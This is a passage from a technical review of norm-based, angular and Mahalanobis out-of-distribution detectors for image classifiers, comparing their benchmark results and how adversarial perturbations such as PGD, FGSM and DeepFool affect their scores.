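S(h) = S_base(h) × (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(tᵢ, h)

The sum runs over the k stored training vectors with the largest values of sᵢ cos(tᵢ, h), where sᵢ is the base score of training vector tᵢ. By default, sᵢ is the energy score, k is 10, and the stored set is a random 1% of the training data.

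Doubling h roughly doubles the energy score and leaves the second factor unchanged, so NNGuide still scores a longer vector in the same direction as more familiar. If h grows at a right angle to the class weights and training vectors, the cosine falls and the energy doesn't rise. NNGuide therefore handles this kind of growth better than CSI does, and much better than GradNorm. The table below assumes that the nearest stored vectors lie along the class channels and have base scores of 10.

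| Position of the feature vector | Energy score | GradNorm | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, (10, 0) | 10.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean image, 400 other channels at 0.5 | 10.0 | 210 | 71 |
| Decision boundary, 400 other channels at 0.5 | 5.7 | 0 | 23 |
| Past the boundary, 400 other channels at 0.5 | 14.0 | 214 | 114 |
| Past the boundary, other channels silent | 14.0 | 14 | 140 |

In the fourth row, NNGuide's penalty is too small to offset the attack. The cosine has dropped to 0.81, but the energy score has risen by 40%, so their product is higher than for the clean image. The attack raises the NNGuide score if the base score grows by a larger factor than the guidance shrinks, which is the same condition as before with the base score in place of the norm.

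Park, Jung and Teoh prove that the score cannot be positive for an input far from all the stored vectors, but the guarantee requires a distance of at least 2 after every vector has been scaled to length 1. Vectors of length 1 are that far apart only if they point in exactly opposite directions. The proof would also work with a distance of √2, which means a right angle between the vectors, but even that is rare in a ReLU layer. ReLU features are never negative, so two vectors form a right angle only if no unit is active in both. The proof therefore doesn't limit the effect of a large base score for most inputs to a ReLU network.

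### Why diffuse growth is not really orthogonal

In the toy example, the 400 extra channels were zero in the training vectors, so growth in those channels was exactly orthogonal to both training directions. In a real ReLU layer, most training vectors have positive activations in many channels, so raising many channels a little moves h partly along the direction that training vectors share.

Suppose a training vector has 10 in its class channel and 0.2 in each of the other 400, so its length is 10.8. A test image starts with the same features, and the attack adds 0.5 to each of those 400 channels. The added vector has length 10, and its component along the training vector is 3.7, so the CSI score rises from 10.8 to 14.5 even though the class channel hasn't changed. If the training vector had 0 in those 400 channels, the score would not have risen.

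This problem may affect logits less. Many well-trained classifiers approach neural collapse, where each class's feature vectors gather around their average and the class weights line up with the class averages. Researchers measure this alignment after subtracting the overall average from each class average, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). In a symmetrical case with class averages of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the centred averages are (5, −5) and (−5, 5), both at right angles to the overall average of (5, 5). Class weights aligned with them would be too, so growth along the overall average would raise the CSI score but leave the logits unchanged. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that collapse often appears on training images without carrying over to test images,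 so this protection may be weak in practice.

Some indirect evidence suggests that ReLU features crowd together. Zhu and He measured the angle between a network's last convolutional features and the subspace spanned by the next layer's weights. Before batch normalisation and ReLU, the angles for familiar and foreign images formed two peaks with little overlap. After both operations, the peaks were closer together and overlapped more. This would be expected if ReLU pushes all vectors into the same positive region, but batch normalisation may explain part of the change, and the plots don't measure a shared average.

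### Scores that use only direction

An angular score drops the norm entirely. The simplest is the cosine to the nearest training vector:

S(h) = maxₘ cos(tₘ, h)

Zhu and He use a different angle. If P h is the part of h that lies in the subspace spanned by the next layer's weights, their score is

S(h) = cos γ = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

Multiplying h by any positive number leaves both scores unchanged, so a larger norm alone can't distort them. Diffuse growth usually lowers both scores, which makes an attacked image look less familiar.

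The two angles can still differ. In the toy example, (5, 5) lies entirely in the subspace of the two class channels, so cos γ is 1.00, but its cosine to the nearest training vector is only 0.71. The subspace score can therefore miss an attack that stops at the boundary, even though the vector's direction is no longer close to that of any training vector. Both scores miss the overshoot to (0, 14), because that attack turns the vector to a direction found in the training data.

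A detector can also treat the irrelevant part of the vector as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe ViM, which measures the length of h outside the main subspace of the training features and adds it to the logits as an extra "virtual" class. In the toy example, the 400 channels contribute a length of 10 outside the class subspace. This added length raises the bare norm, but it makes ViM score the image as more out-of-distribution.

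Some detectors combine a feature's norm and direction without multiplying them. Zhu and He feed three cosines and the feature norm into a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If the boundary is linear and the norm has a positive weight, a large enough norm can outweigh unfavorable cosines. A curved boundary could reject vectors with unusually large norms, but only if the data used to fit it lead to such a boundary.

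### Distance scores make the opposite mistake

The Mahalanobis score compares h with each class average μ_c, relative to the spread Σ of the training features:

S(h) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

To see the effect of length alone, multiply h by a number α. The squared distance to one class average becomes

α² hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2α hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term dominates when α is large, so a long enough vector always looks out-of-distribution. When α is close to zero, only the last term is left. If h is poorly aligned with the class average, the middle term is small, and shrinking h keeps lowering the distance until the vector's length is almost zero.

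Müller and Hein tested this on a SwinV2 transformer trained for ImageNet, using foreign images from NINCO. They multiplied the foreign images' feature vectors by a constant and left those of the familiar images unchanged. At the original length, 58.2% of the foreign images passed as familiar at the usual 95% threshold. None passed when their vectors were twice as long, and all passed when the vectors were half as long or shorter, even at zero length.

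The experiment changed the features directly, so it doesn't show that an attacker can achieve the same scaling by changing pixels. But it separates length from direction, unlike the label attacks in earlier sections.

A vector of zeros can look familiar because it has no random variation. The SwinV2 layer has 1,024 features. If the feature vectors of familiar images followed the Gaussian model behind the score, random variation alone would give them an average squared distance of about 1,024 from their class average, and 95% of them would fall below about 1,100. The squared distance for a vector of zeros depends only on how far the class average is from zero. If that squared distance is 400, the vector of zeros looks more familiar than a typical photograph.

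If an out-of-distribution image has hᵀΣ⁻¹h = 1,200, hᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c = 100 and μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c = 400, its squared distance from μ_c is 1,400, and the detector rejects it. Doubling h increases the squared distance to 4,800, while halving h reduces it to 600, well inside the range of familiar images.

Müller and Hein suggest that the same weakness explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images. Such images contain little variation and often produce small activations. An attack that shortens the feature vector could exploit the weakness too. The attacks on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP described earlier reduced the largest activation, but they weren't tested against a Mahalanobis detector.

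The vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe has norms that vary little, and Müller and Hein found no correlation between norm and Mahalanobis score in it. But the formula still has a term that grows with α², so an attack that pushed the norm far outside its normal range would increase the distance in this model too.

The Mahalanobis++ method divides every feature vector by its norm before computing the averages and the distance. This removes the effect of length, so the Mahalanobis score depends only on the vector's direction, but an attacker can still turn the vector towards a class average.

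Density estimates can make a similar error. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses a normalizing flow, a model that learns how probable each feature vector is, and notes that a perfect photograph of a cat could look out-of-distribution because its features have an unusually high norm. However, the paper found no correlation between norm and likelihood for a flow trained on unnormalised features, so this failure is possible but not general.

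### Foreign images accepted, familiar images mislabelled

The consequences also depend on which image the attacker starts from. The table shows the effect of the change in norm alone, ignoring any change in direction.

| Effect of the attack | Norm or product score | Unnormalised distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthens a foreign image's vector | May accept it as familiar | Usually rejects it |
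| Shortens a foreign image's vector | Usually rejects it | May accept it as familiar |
| Lengthens a familiar image's vector | Accepts it, possibly with a wrong label | May reject it |
| Shortens a familiar image's vector | May reject it | Usually accepts it, possibly with a wrong label |

A short starting vector may help an attacker who wants a foreign image accepted. A label attack first cancels evidence for the current class, and there is less to cancel when the vector is short. Suppose a perturbation moves the features by 10, at 150° to the starting vector h. A familiar vector of length 10 shrinks to 5.2, while a foreign vector of length 4 grows to 6.8. Real perturbations may move the two images by different amounts, but the example is a reason to measure norm inflation separately for familiar and foreign images.

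An out-of-distribution image also has no correct label, so the attacker has to push it either towards a chosen class or away from the class the network currently predicts. Targeting a class should help the attacker beat a CSI or energy score, because it pushes the features in a direction that makes the image score as more in-distribution.

An attacker who alters a familiar image usually wants the classifier to mislabel it, and the detector is useful only if it rejects the altered image. An attack that stops at the decision boundary with few side effects lowers both the norm and the projection, so a norm-based detector may catch it. An attack that continues well past the boundary can restore both, in which case the detector accepts the mislabeled image. The CIFAR-100 label attacks by Chen, Li and colleagues evaded the softmax score without targeting it.

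An attacker may also want familiar images rejected, for example to make a system unusable. Against the energy score, the attacker would lower the score instead of raising it, for instance by shortening the vector. Botschen and colleagues considered training on familiar images perturbed in this way but found that it significantly degraded performance, so their defence trains only on perturbed outliers.

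## How reliable are norm-based scores when nobody attacks them?

On clean images, a norm-based score can be one of the best out-of-distribution detectors, but it can fail when the network, layer or test data changes. It works best with networks trained with a contrastive loss and layers chosen for detection. In many large ImageNet models, natural out-of-distribution photographs tend to have longer feature vectors than in-distribution ones, so a detector that rejects short vectors would often rank images in the wrong order.

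### Results on standard benchmarks

In the one-class CIFAR-10 tests by Tack and colleagues, the full CSI score averaged an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 92.7% for the norm alone and 90.1% for both the cosine alone and the best earlier method they list. Multiplying the norm by the cosine may not account for the whole gain over the norm, because the full score also includes rotation terms and averages over random alterations of each image. The AUROC also varied widely between classes. It was 99.1% with cars as the familiar class but 86.4% with cats, which means that an image from another class outscored a cat image in about one pair out of seven.

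Park and colleagues tested their negative-aware norm on a larger problem, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss, which makes the feature vectors of images in the same class point in similar directions. The table gives FPR95, the share of foreign images accepted, so lower is better. KNN measures the distance to nearby training vectors.

| Score | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Texture | Average |
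|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-aware norm | 15.9% | 29.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 31.6% |
| Energy | 21.0% | 47.1% | 51.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| ViM | 27.8% | 48.1% | 57.8% | 14.5% | 37.0% |
| KNN | 38.3% | 58.2% | 61.8% | 19.3% | 44.4% |

The norm has the best average but does badly on textures. Park and colleagues explain this with their theory that the norm is a form of classifier confidence, which can be high for inputs far from the training data.

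These results provide little evidence about length on its own. The plain L1 norm was hardly better than guessing in this ImageNet network and accepted 95.2% of out-of-distribution images, so most of the information was in how many units an image switched off. On CIFAR-10, the plain norm was usable, with an FPR95 of 43.0%, and the division lowered that to 30.1%.

The negative-aware norm is most attractive when there are no labels, because the energy score needs a classifier. In an ImageNet network trained without labels, it accepted 51.1% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 65.0% for KNN. It also combines well with distance scores. On CIFAR-10, dividing the KNN distance by the negative-aware norm gave an FPR95 of 25.1%, lower than either score alone (27.0% and 30.1%).

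### Choosing a layer with scrambled images

Yu and colleagues' feature-map norm works better at some blocks than at others, so they need a way to choose a block without knowing which out-of-distribution images a deployed detector will receive. To do this, they cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. The shuffled image keeps the colours and much of the fine texture of the original but no longer shows the object.

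For every block B, they compute the NormRatio, which compares the N training images xᵢ with their scrambled versions x̂ᵢ:

R(B) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ; B) / f(x̂ᵢ; B)

Here f is the feature-map norm at that block. They pick the block with the largest ratio and use its norm as the score for all later images. If the norm at one block averages about 12 for intact images and 8 for their scrambled versions, the ratio is about 1.5. A block where both average about 10 has a ratio near 1 and would be a poor choice.

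In the tests, the block with the largest ratio was also the one that detected real foreign images best, and for each CIFAR-10 architecture, the method selected the same block in all five training runs. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the norms overlap. Suppose three of four images have a ratio of 1.1 at some block and the fourth has a ratio of 6. The average is 2.3, so the method would select this block over one where every image has a ratio of 1.5, even though the second block distinguishes most of the images more clearly.

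| Network and familiar data | Chosen block | Norm, FPR95 | Best rival, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | One before the last | 25.7% | 29.1% (ODIN) |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | One before the last | 13.5% | 28.7% (energy) |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Two before the last | 39.3% | 46.5% (energy) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | One before the last | 35.5% | 31.4% (energy with clipping) |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Last | 27.6% | 53.5% (energy) |
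| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 35.6% | 49.4% (ODIN) |

ODIN is the softmax score with rescaled logits and a slightly altered input. WRN28 is a wide residual network.

The norm does better in five of the six comparisons, but the averages hide large differences between test sets. Two of the CIFAR-10 test sets come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. One contains cropped images and the other contains resized ones. In VGG11, the norm wrongly accepted 3.4% of the cropped images and 71.2% of the resized ones, while the energy score accepted 18.5% and 53.0%. The norm was therefore much better than energy on the cropped images and much worse on the resized ones, so a large part of its success must depend on how the images were prepared, not on what they show.

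Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. Early blocks respond to edges, so the detailed resized scenes produce larger norms there than CIFAR-10 images do. The norms fall in deeper blocks, where filters respond to whole objects, but a shallow network has few such blocks. The deeper WRN28 accepted only 8.1% of the resized scenes. Visually simple house numbers produced small norms in every block except the last.

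Their results also complicate the explanation that Park and colleagues give for textures. The feature-map norm accepted 20.1% of the ImageNet texture images in ResNet50 and 8.6% in MobileNetV3, and it beat every rival score in all three networks, so textures are not inherently hard for a norm. The two groups computed different quantities at different layers of differently trained networks, and any of these differences could have reversed the result.

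### When foreign images have the longer vectors

In Kang and colleagues' network for predicting age from photographs, impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, raised the norm, while Gaussian blur lowered it.

A simple edge filter illustrates one possible reason. Suppose it subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and a ReLU sets negative results to zero. A row of pixels (2, 2, 8, 8) gives (0, 6, 0), whose norm is 6. Blurring the row to (2, 4, 6, 8) gives (2, 2, 2), with a norm of about 3.5. If noise instead turns the second pixel of the original row white (10), the row becomes (2, 10, 8, 8) and the norm rises to 8. Later layers could cancel this difference, but in the face network they evidently didn't. A norm threshold would then tend to reject blurred faces and accept noisy ones.

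Natural photographs can cause the same problem. NINCO is a set of out-of-distribution images for ImageNet, from which its makers removed anything belonging to an ImageNet class. Müller and Hein compared feature norms in a range of publicly available models and found that NINCO images often had larger norms than ImageNet test images, whether or not the model had been pretrained on a larger dataset. This does not hold for every model or image. In the SwinV2 transformer they studied most closely, many NINCO images had fairly small norms.

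Müller and Hein didn't test a detector that uses the feature norm alone, so the finding doesn't include an error rate for one. But such a detector would do worse than guessing wherever the out-of-distribution image has the larger norm in most pairs.

They suggest that Park and colleagues saw the opposite pattern because they mostly used simple networks and very long training. The ImageNet ResNet-50 is not a simple network, but the plain norm barely worked on it anyway. The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest, since neither found the plain norm to be a good detector for off-the-shelf ImageNet models.

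The cleaning of NINCO also matters for the other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of their supposedly out-of-distribution images contained ImageNet objects, such as a king penguin or a honeycomb. Accepting a picture of a king penguin is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

### Dividing by the norm before measuring distance

The Mahalanobis score fails instead because it depends on the length of the feature vector. In the rescaling test described earlier, halving the lengths of the foreign feature vectors made all of them pass as familiar. Müller and Hein found the same dependence without rescaling. In SwinV2, ConvNeXt and CLIP models, the detector classified images with short vectors as familiar and images with long ones as foreign, whichever dataset they came from.

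Mahalanobis++ traces this to the assumption that the features of every class have the same spread. If vectors are long in some classes and short in others, a single estimate of the spread is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. In SwinV2, the paper's measure of how far individual classes deviate from the shared estimate fell from 0.26 to 0.12 when each vector was divided by its length. The 5% of familiar images that the detector rejects also came from more classes, 728 of the 1,000 instead of 634.

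Across 44 ImageNet models and five foreign datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On NINCO alone it fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Some individual results, averaged over the five datasets, show how much depends on the model:

| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 43.2% | 28.1% |
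| ViT-B, augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

Mahalanobis++ also fixed failures on artificial images. There are 17 simple test sets of images such as noise patterns and plain colours, and a detector fails a set if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis score failed 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP model, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with either. Such images usually have short feature vectors, so a score that rejects short vectors should catch many of them without modification.

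Only three of the 44 models got worse, and two of them were vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their norms already varied little, so there was no distortion for the division to remove. The augreg2 model in the table has the same architecture and started from the same pretrained checkpoint, but its final training used a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classified images slightly more accurately, at 85.1% against 84.5%, but accepted twice as many foreign images with the unnormalised Mahalanobis score, so neither architecture nor accuracy would have revealed the problem.

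The third exception is an ordinary ResNet50, where the division helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two harder datasets, whose images resemble ImageNet, but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three easier ones. ResNet101 showed the same split, with FPR95 rising from 27.7% to 33.4% on the easier datasets. In these networks, the length seems to have carried useful information about images far from the training data, and Mahalanobis++ removes that information when it divides by the length.

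### Normalising during training

Another remedy is to train the network differently. T2FNorm, one of several such methods that Müller and Hein describe, trains the classifier on feature vectors divided by their length, then uses their original length as the OOD score. LogitNorm applies a similar division to the logits. This division stops the network from lowering its loss just by making the vector longer.

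Feature vectors can still grow longer as a by-product of changing their direction, as in contrastive training, so their length may still distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. This approach requires retraining, which may be impossible for a large pretrained model because the original data are often private. Müller and Hein therefore prefer methods that work on a network that is already trained.

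Their benchmark includes a ResNet50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which compares vectors only by their cosine. This network gives some idea of what happens when training depends on direction, though the parallel with T2FNorm is loose because the loss usually acts on the output of a small extra network. The energy score accepted 47.3% of foreign images in this network, compared with 95.9% in the ordinary ResNet50. Its classification accuracy was about two points lower, and other differences in training may have contributed to the gap in acceptance rates.

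On this network, the Mahalanobis distance score accepted 95.5% of out-of-distribution images when the features kept their original norm, and 44.5% when they were divided by it. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced the rate from 81.8% to 18.6% for one network of the same kind and from 78.7% to 17.6% for another. A detector for such a network should either use the norm deliberately or remove it.

Park and colleagues report a much better Mahalanobis result than Müller and Hein, 46.3% compared with 93.7%, for a ResNet-50 trained with the same type of loss to almost the same accuracy. The choice of test data can't explain the difference. Müller and Hein averaged over three datasets, including iNaturalist and textures, where Park and colleagues measured 35.0% and 15.0%. With those two values, the average could not exceed 50%, even if the detector missed every image in the third dataset. The two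 groups may have used different layers or prepared the features differently.

### Clipping large activations

ReAct leaves the network's weights alone and caps each feature at a threshold c before computing the logits:

hᵢ′ = min(hᵢ, c)

Clipping, which caps each activation at a threshold c, was motivated by the observation that out-of-distribution images often produce a few unusually large activations. For example, suppose an out-of-distribution image has the feature vector (9, 1, 1, 1), an in-distribution image has (4, 4, 4, 4), and c = 4. Clipping lowers the first vector's L1 norm from 12 to 7 and leaves the second's at 16, so the gap widens from 4 to 9.

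If the familiar images have the outsized activations, the same operation can reverse the ranking. Let the familiar vector be (9, 1, 1, 1) and the foreign one (3, 3, 2, 2). Their L1 norms are 12 and 10 before clipping, and 7 and 10 after it. Something like this may have happened in the following tests of the energy score, of which the first five are from Yu and colleagues and the last two from Müller and Hein:

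| Network and familiar data | Energy, FPR95 | Energy with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 58.4% | 31.4% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | 61.6% | 55.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | 28.7% | 86.2% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 53.5% | 98.9% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained, ImageNet | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| ResNet50, other weights and test sets | 95.9% | 99.4% |

With VGG16, clipping gave an AUROC of only 39.0%, worse than guessing. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, clipping lowered the average FPR95 only from 53.0% to 51.0%. Clipping is risky unless someone has first checked which images produce the large activations.

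Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the direction of the last feature vector but replacing its length with the norm from the block chosen by NormRatio. This lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 29.7% to 17.6% in ResNet18 and from 46.5% to 35.4% in VGG11. Both results are better than those from the chosen norm alone, so the direction added information. In WRN28, the replacement helped less, lowering FPR95 from 28.7% to 24.0%, and the norm alone did much better at 13.5%.

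### Scores based on angles

An angular score avoids the problem of unreliable lengths, but other scores may use the directions better. On NINCO with SwinV2, a plain cosine score accepted 45.9% of images, the Mahalanobis score 58.2%, and Mahalanobis++ 31.3%. With the augreg transformer, where length did no harm, the cosine score accepted 53.4% and the ordinary Mahalanobis score only 31.3%.

This is probably because a cosine treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance penalises a deviation more heavily in directions where the training features vary little. Mahalanobis++ keeps this weighting after scaling the features to unit length, and it beat the cosine-based scores on NINCO in all but two of the 44 models.

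Angles can also be measured relative to the average training vector instead of zero. These relative angles depend on a vector's length, whereas an ordinary cosine does not. Suppose the average is (5, 5) and a familiar vector is (10, 0), so their difference is (5, −5). Doubling the vector to (20, 0) leaves its own direction unchanged, but the difference becomes (15, −5), a turn of about 27°. Shrinking the vector to zero gives (−5, −5), a turn of 90° from the original difference. A relative angle can therefore flag a vector that is unusually long or short.

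### Conditions for trusting the norm on clean data

The training loss is the first thing to check. The good results for norms come from networks that learned to tell classes or individual images apart. The age-predicting network learned to output a number, which gives no general reason to expect longer vectors for familiar faces than for noisy ones. Even among classifiers, a modest change in the last stage of training can alter how norms behave, as it did between the augreg and augreg2 models, so norm-based scores need to be checked again for each new set of weights.

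Even the order of operations within a network block affects how well the norm detects out-of-distribution images. A standard ResNet block applies a convolution and then batch normalisation, which rescales the result using statistics from the training data. Yu and colleagues argue that this can inflate the response to out-of-distribution images just before the block adds that response to its input. In a ResNet18 they built to normalise before convolving, the norm's average FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. It fell from 62.5% to 49.3% on Places365 but rose from 31.2% to 36.9% on textures.

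Layer width also has an effect. Park and colleagues varied the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 between 8 and 4,096 units. Wider layers tended to improve the negative-aware norm, while the plain L1 norm was more sensitive to the choice of width.

No single layer is a safe default for computing the norm. Selecting by NormRatio gave the last block in two of the six networks and an earlier block in the other four. Scrambled training images are an easy way to make the choice, but they represent only one kind of out-of-distribution input, images with plenty of detail and no object.

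The norm is most dependable for foreign images that are visually simpler than the training data, such as house numbers or plain colours, and least dependable for detailed scenes and photographs that resemble the training images. The ResNet18 norm had a better average than the energy score over all six datasets, but on Places365, whose pictures are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, it accepted 62.5% of images, compared with 43.7% for the energy score. A useful test set would therefore include foreign images that are less complex than the training data, about as complex, and more complex, with a separate error rate for each group.

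## How do norm-based detectors compare with other feature statistics under attack?

Scores that grow with the feature norm are among the worst at detecting strong label attacks, and Mahalanobis distances are among the best. But on ordinarily trained networks, attacks on the score itself have defeated norm-scaled, angular and distance scores alike. The detectors that resisted these attacks better used adversarial training or scored many noisy copies of each image.

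None of the comparisons below includes a detector that thresholds the norm alone. The closest substitutes are the energy score and the maximum logit, which depend on the norm through an inner product.

### Sixteen detectors under label attacks

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, attacked the test images of several classifiers and checked whether 16 post-hoc detectors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it, could tell the attacked images from the clean ones. The attacks aimed only to change the predicted label. All the images were familiar, so the test covers familiar images that receive a wrong label but not foreign images that pass as familiar.

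The table gives AUROC under PGD, grouped by how each score uses the norm. A high value counts as success here because it means the score rated attacked images as less familiar than clean ones. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| How the score uses the norm | Detectors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with it, through the logits | Energy, maximum logit, ReAct, DICE, ASH, SCALE, NNGuide | 30.3–45.2% | 16.2–25.1% | 0.1–4.2% |
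| Only through the class probabilities | Softmax, GEN, ODIN, KL matching | 33.3–60.9% | 17.6–45.8% | 0.2–40.8% |
| Through products of pairs of activations | Gram matrices | 22.5% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
| Logits, minus a penalty for length outside the main subspace | ViM | 56.8% | 42.8% | 5.2% |
| Ignores it | KNN on vectors of length 1 | 69.2% | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Distance, usually larger for long vectors | Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis | 82.7–84.5% | 77.1–84.2% | 95.2–99.95% |

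DICE, ASH and SCALE are variants of the energy score that first prune or rescale weights or activations. Lorenz and colleagues also report results for ImageNet-200 and for a Swin transformer, but the two sets of figures are identical. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the table leaves both out.

The energy score's AUROC on ImageNet was 0.12%, so the attacked image scored as more familiar than the clean one in 99.88% of random pairs. This is consistent with an attack that continues far past the decision boundary and produces much larger logits than clean images do.

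This result doesn't show that longer feature vectors caused the failure. The softmax score can't exceed 1, however long the vector becomes, and it reached only 4.1% on the same images. High confidence in the wrong class is enough to mislead both scores, and a network can become more confident because the vector turned, grew, or both. Lorenz and colleagues didn't measure the vector's norm or angle.

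KNN, which compares directions, did much better than the logit scores, though on ImageNet it was still close to chance, as one would expect if PGD turns many vectors towards the training vectors of the wrong class. ViM's penalty should catch diffuse growth, but on ImageNet the larger logits seem to have outweighed it.

The Mahalanobis result has two possible explanations. One is norm inflation, since a long enough vector always has a large Mahalanobis distance. The other is movement in directions where the training features vary little, which also increases the distance and which Li and Li found in attacked images. Running Mahalanobis++, which ignores length, on the same attacked images would distinguish between the two. If detection stayed near 99.95%, length could not be the cause.

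Even detectors with good results miss many attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector still accepted 47.8% of the PGD images at the usual 95% threshold.

### Weak attacks reverse the ranking

The same study also includes the FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD attacks. Masked PGD alters only a small random patch of the image but doesn't limit how much the pixels there can change, so the change is visible.

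| Attack | Energy, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | Energy, ImageNet | Mahalanobis, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.6% | 84.5% | 0.1% | 99.95% |
| Masked PGD | 73.8% | 69.9% | 10.6% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.7% | 79.6% | 63.8% | 49.2% |

DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where the energy in the toy example was 5.7 instead of 10. Its images should therefore look less familiar, and they did on both datasets. FGSM changed only 59% of the CIFAR-10 labels, so many of its images may also have ended up near a boundary.

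The Mahalanobis score has the reverse weakness. On ImageNet it detected nearly every PGD image but was no better than guessing on DeepFool images. The plain version was near guessing on FGSM, and the relative version, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, was near guessing on masked PGD, at 51.0%. Lorenz and colleagues write that the two versions partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on this network, but their figures support that only for PGD.

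They also advise against evaluating detectors with FGSM because it is a weak attack. That advice is sound for measuring a classifier's robustness, but a detector that catches a strong attack can miss a weak one, so leaving out FGSM would have hidden the most interesting failure in the table. Detecting label attacks in general would require both kinds of score, or at least a rule that rejects images whose energy is unusually low or whose distance is unusually high.

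### What a larger budget does

If PGD misleads the energy score by going too far, a larger budget should make the energy score worse and the Mahalanobis score better. Kalita and Singh (2026) provide figures to check this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They ran PGD label attacks on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with three random seeds each, and computed the same scores on out-of-distribution images.

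| Score (AUROC) | PGD 2/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Energy | 36.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Consistency score | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Embedding drift | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

Both expected trends appear. The softmax and energy scores also fail almost identically at every budget, although only the energy score can keep rising with the norm. Its unlimited growth therefore did not visibly worsen its failure here.

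With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 2.2% for the energy score, while Lorenz and colleagues measured 39.6%. Nearly every attack succeeded in both studies, so the networks or the attack settings must make a large difference. An AUROC for the energy score under PGD therefore means little without those details.

The last two rows of the table, the consistency score and embedding drift, come from altering the image slightly in six ways and measuring what changes. The alterations are a small rotation and mild changes in brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score averages two numbers, the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and one minus the average change in confidence. If four of the six altered copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.9) / 2,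 or about 0.78. Embedding drift is the distance that the penultimate feature vector moves under the same alterations.

Drift detected attacks best at every budget, but it was the worst of the five detectors on house numbers. Its score may also depend on the norm, because a vector twice as long that turns by the same angle moves twice as far. Part of the signal could therefore come from longer vectors unless the score divides by their length.

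An attacker can account for these checks too. Kalita and Singh added a penalty to the attack for predictions that change under the alterations, and tested it on four of the models at 4/255 and 8/255. With a heavy penalty at 8/255, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 5%, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the label. They take this to mean that an attacker can rarely fool the classifier and keep its predictions stable at once. Their middle setting looks less reassuring, because 86% of attacks still succeeded and the AUROC was 67%, down from 76% with no penalty. They tried only this objective, with 20 steps, and do not claim robustness.

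### Local dimension, density and gradients

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the training data seem to fill around a test vector. Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from the test vector to its k nearest training vectors, in increasing order. The usual estimate is

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

Neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality estimate of about 1.7. If an attack moves the vector away from all four neighbours, to distances of 11, 12, 13 and 14, the estimate rises to about 8.5. It rises because the neighbours are now almost equally distant, as is typical in high-dimensional data. A detector that treats a high estimate as suspicious would therefore tend to flag a greatly lengthened vector, as the Mahalanobis score does. It would be of little use for detecting a vector that the attack has moved into the middle of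 another class.

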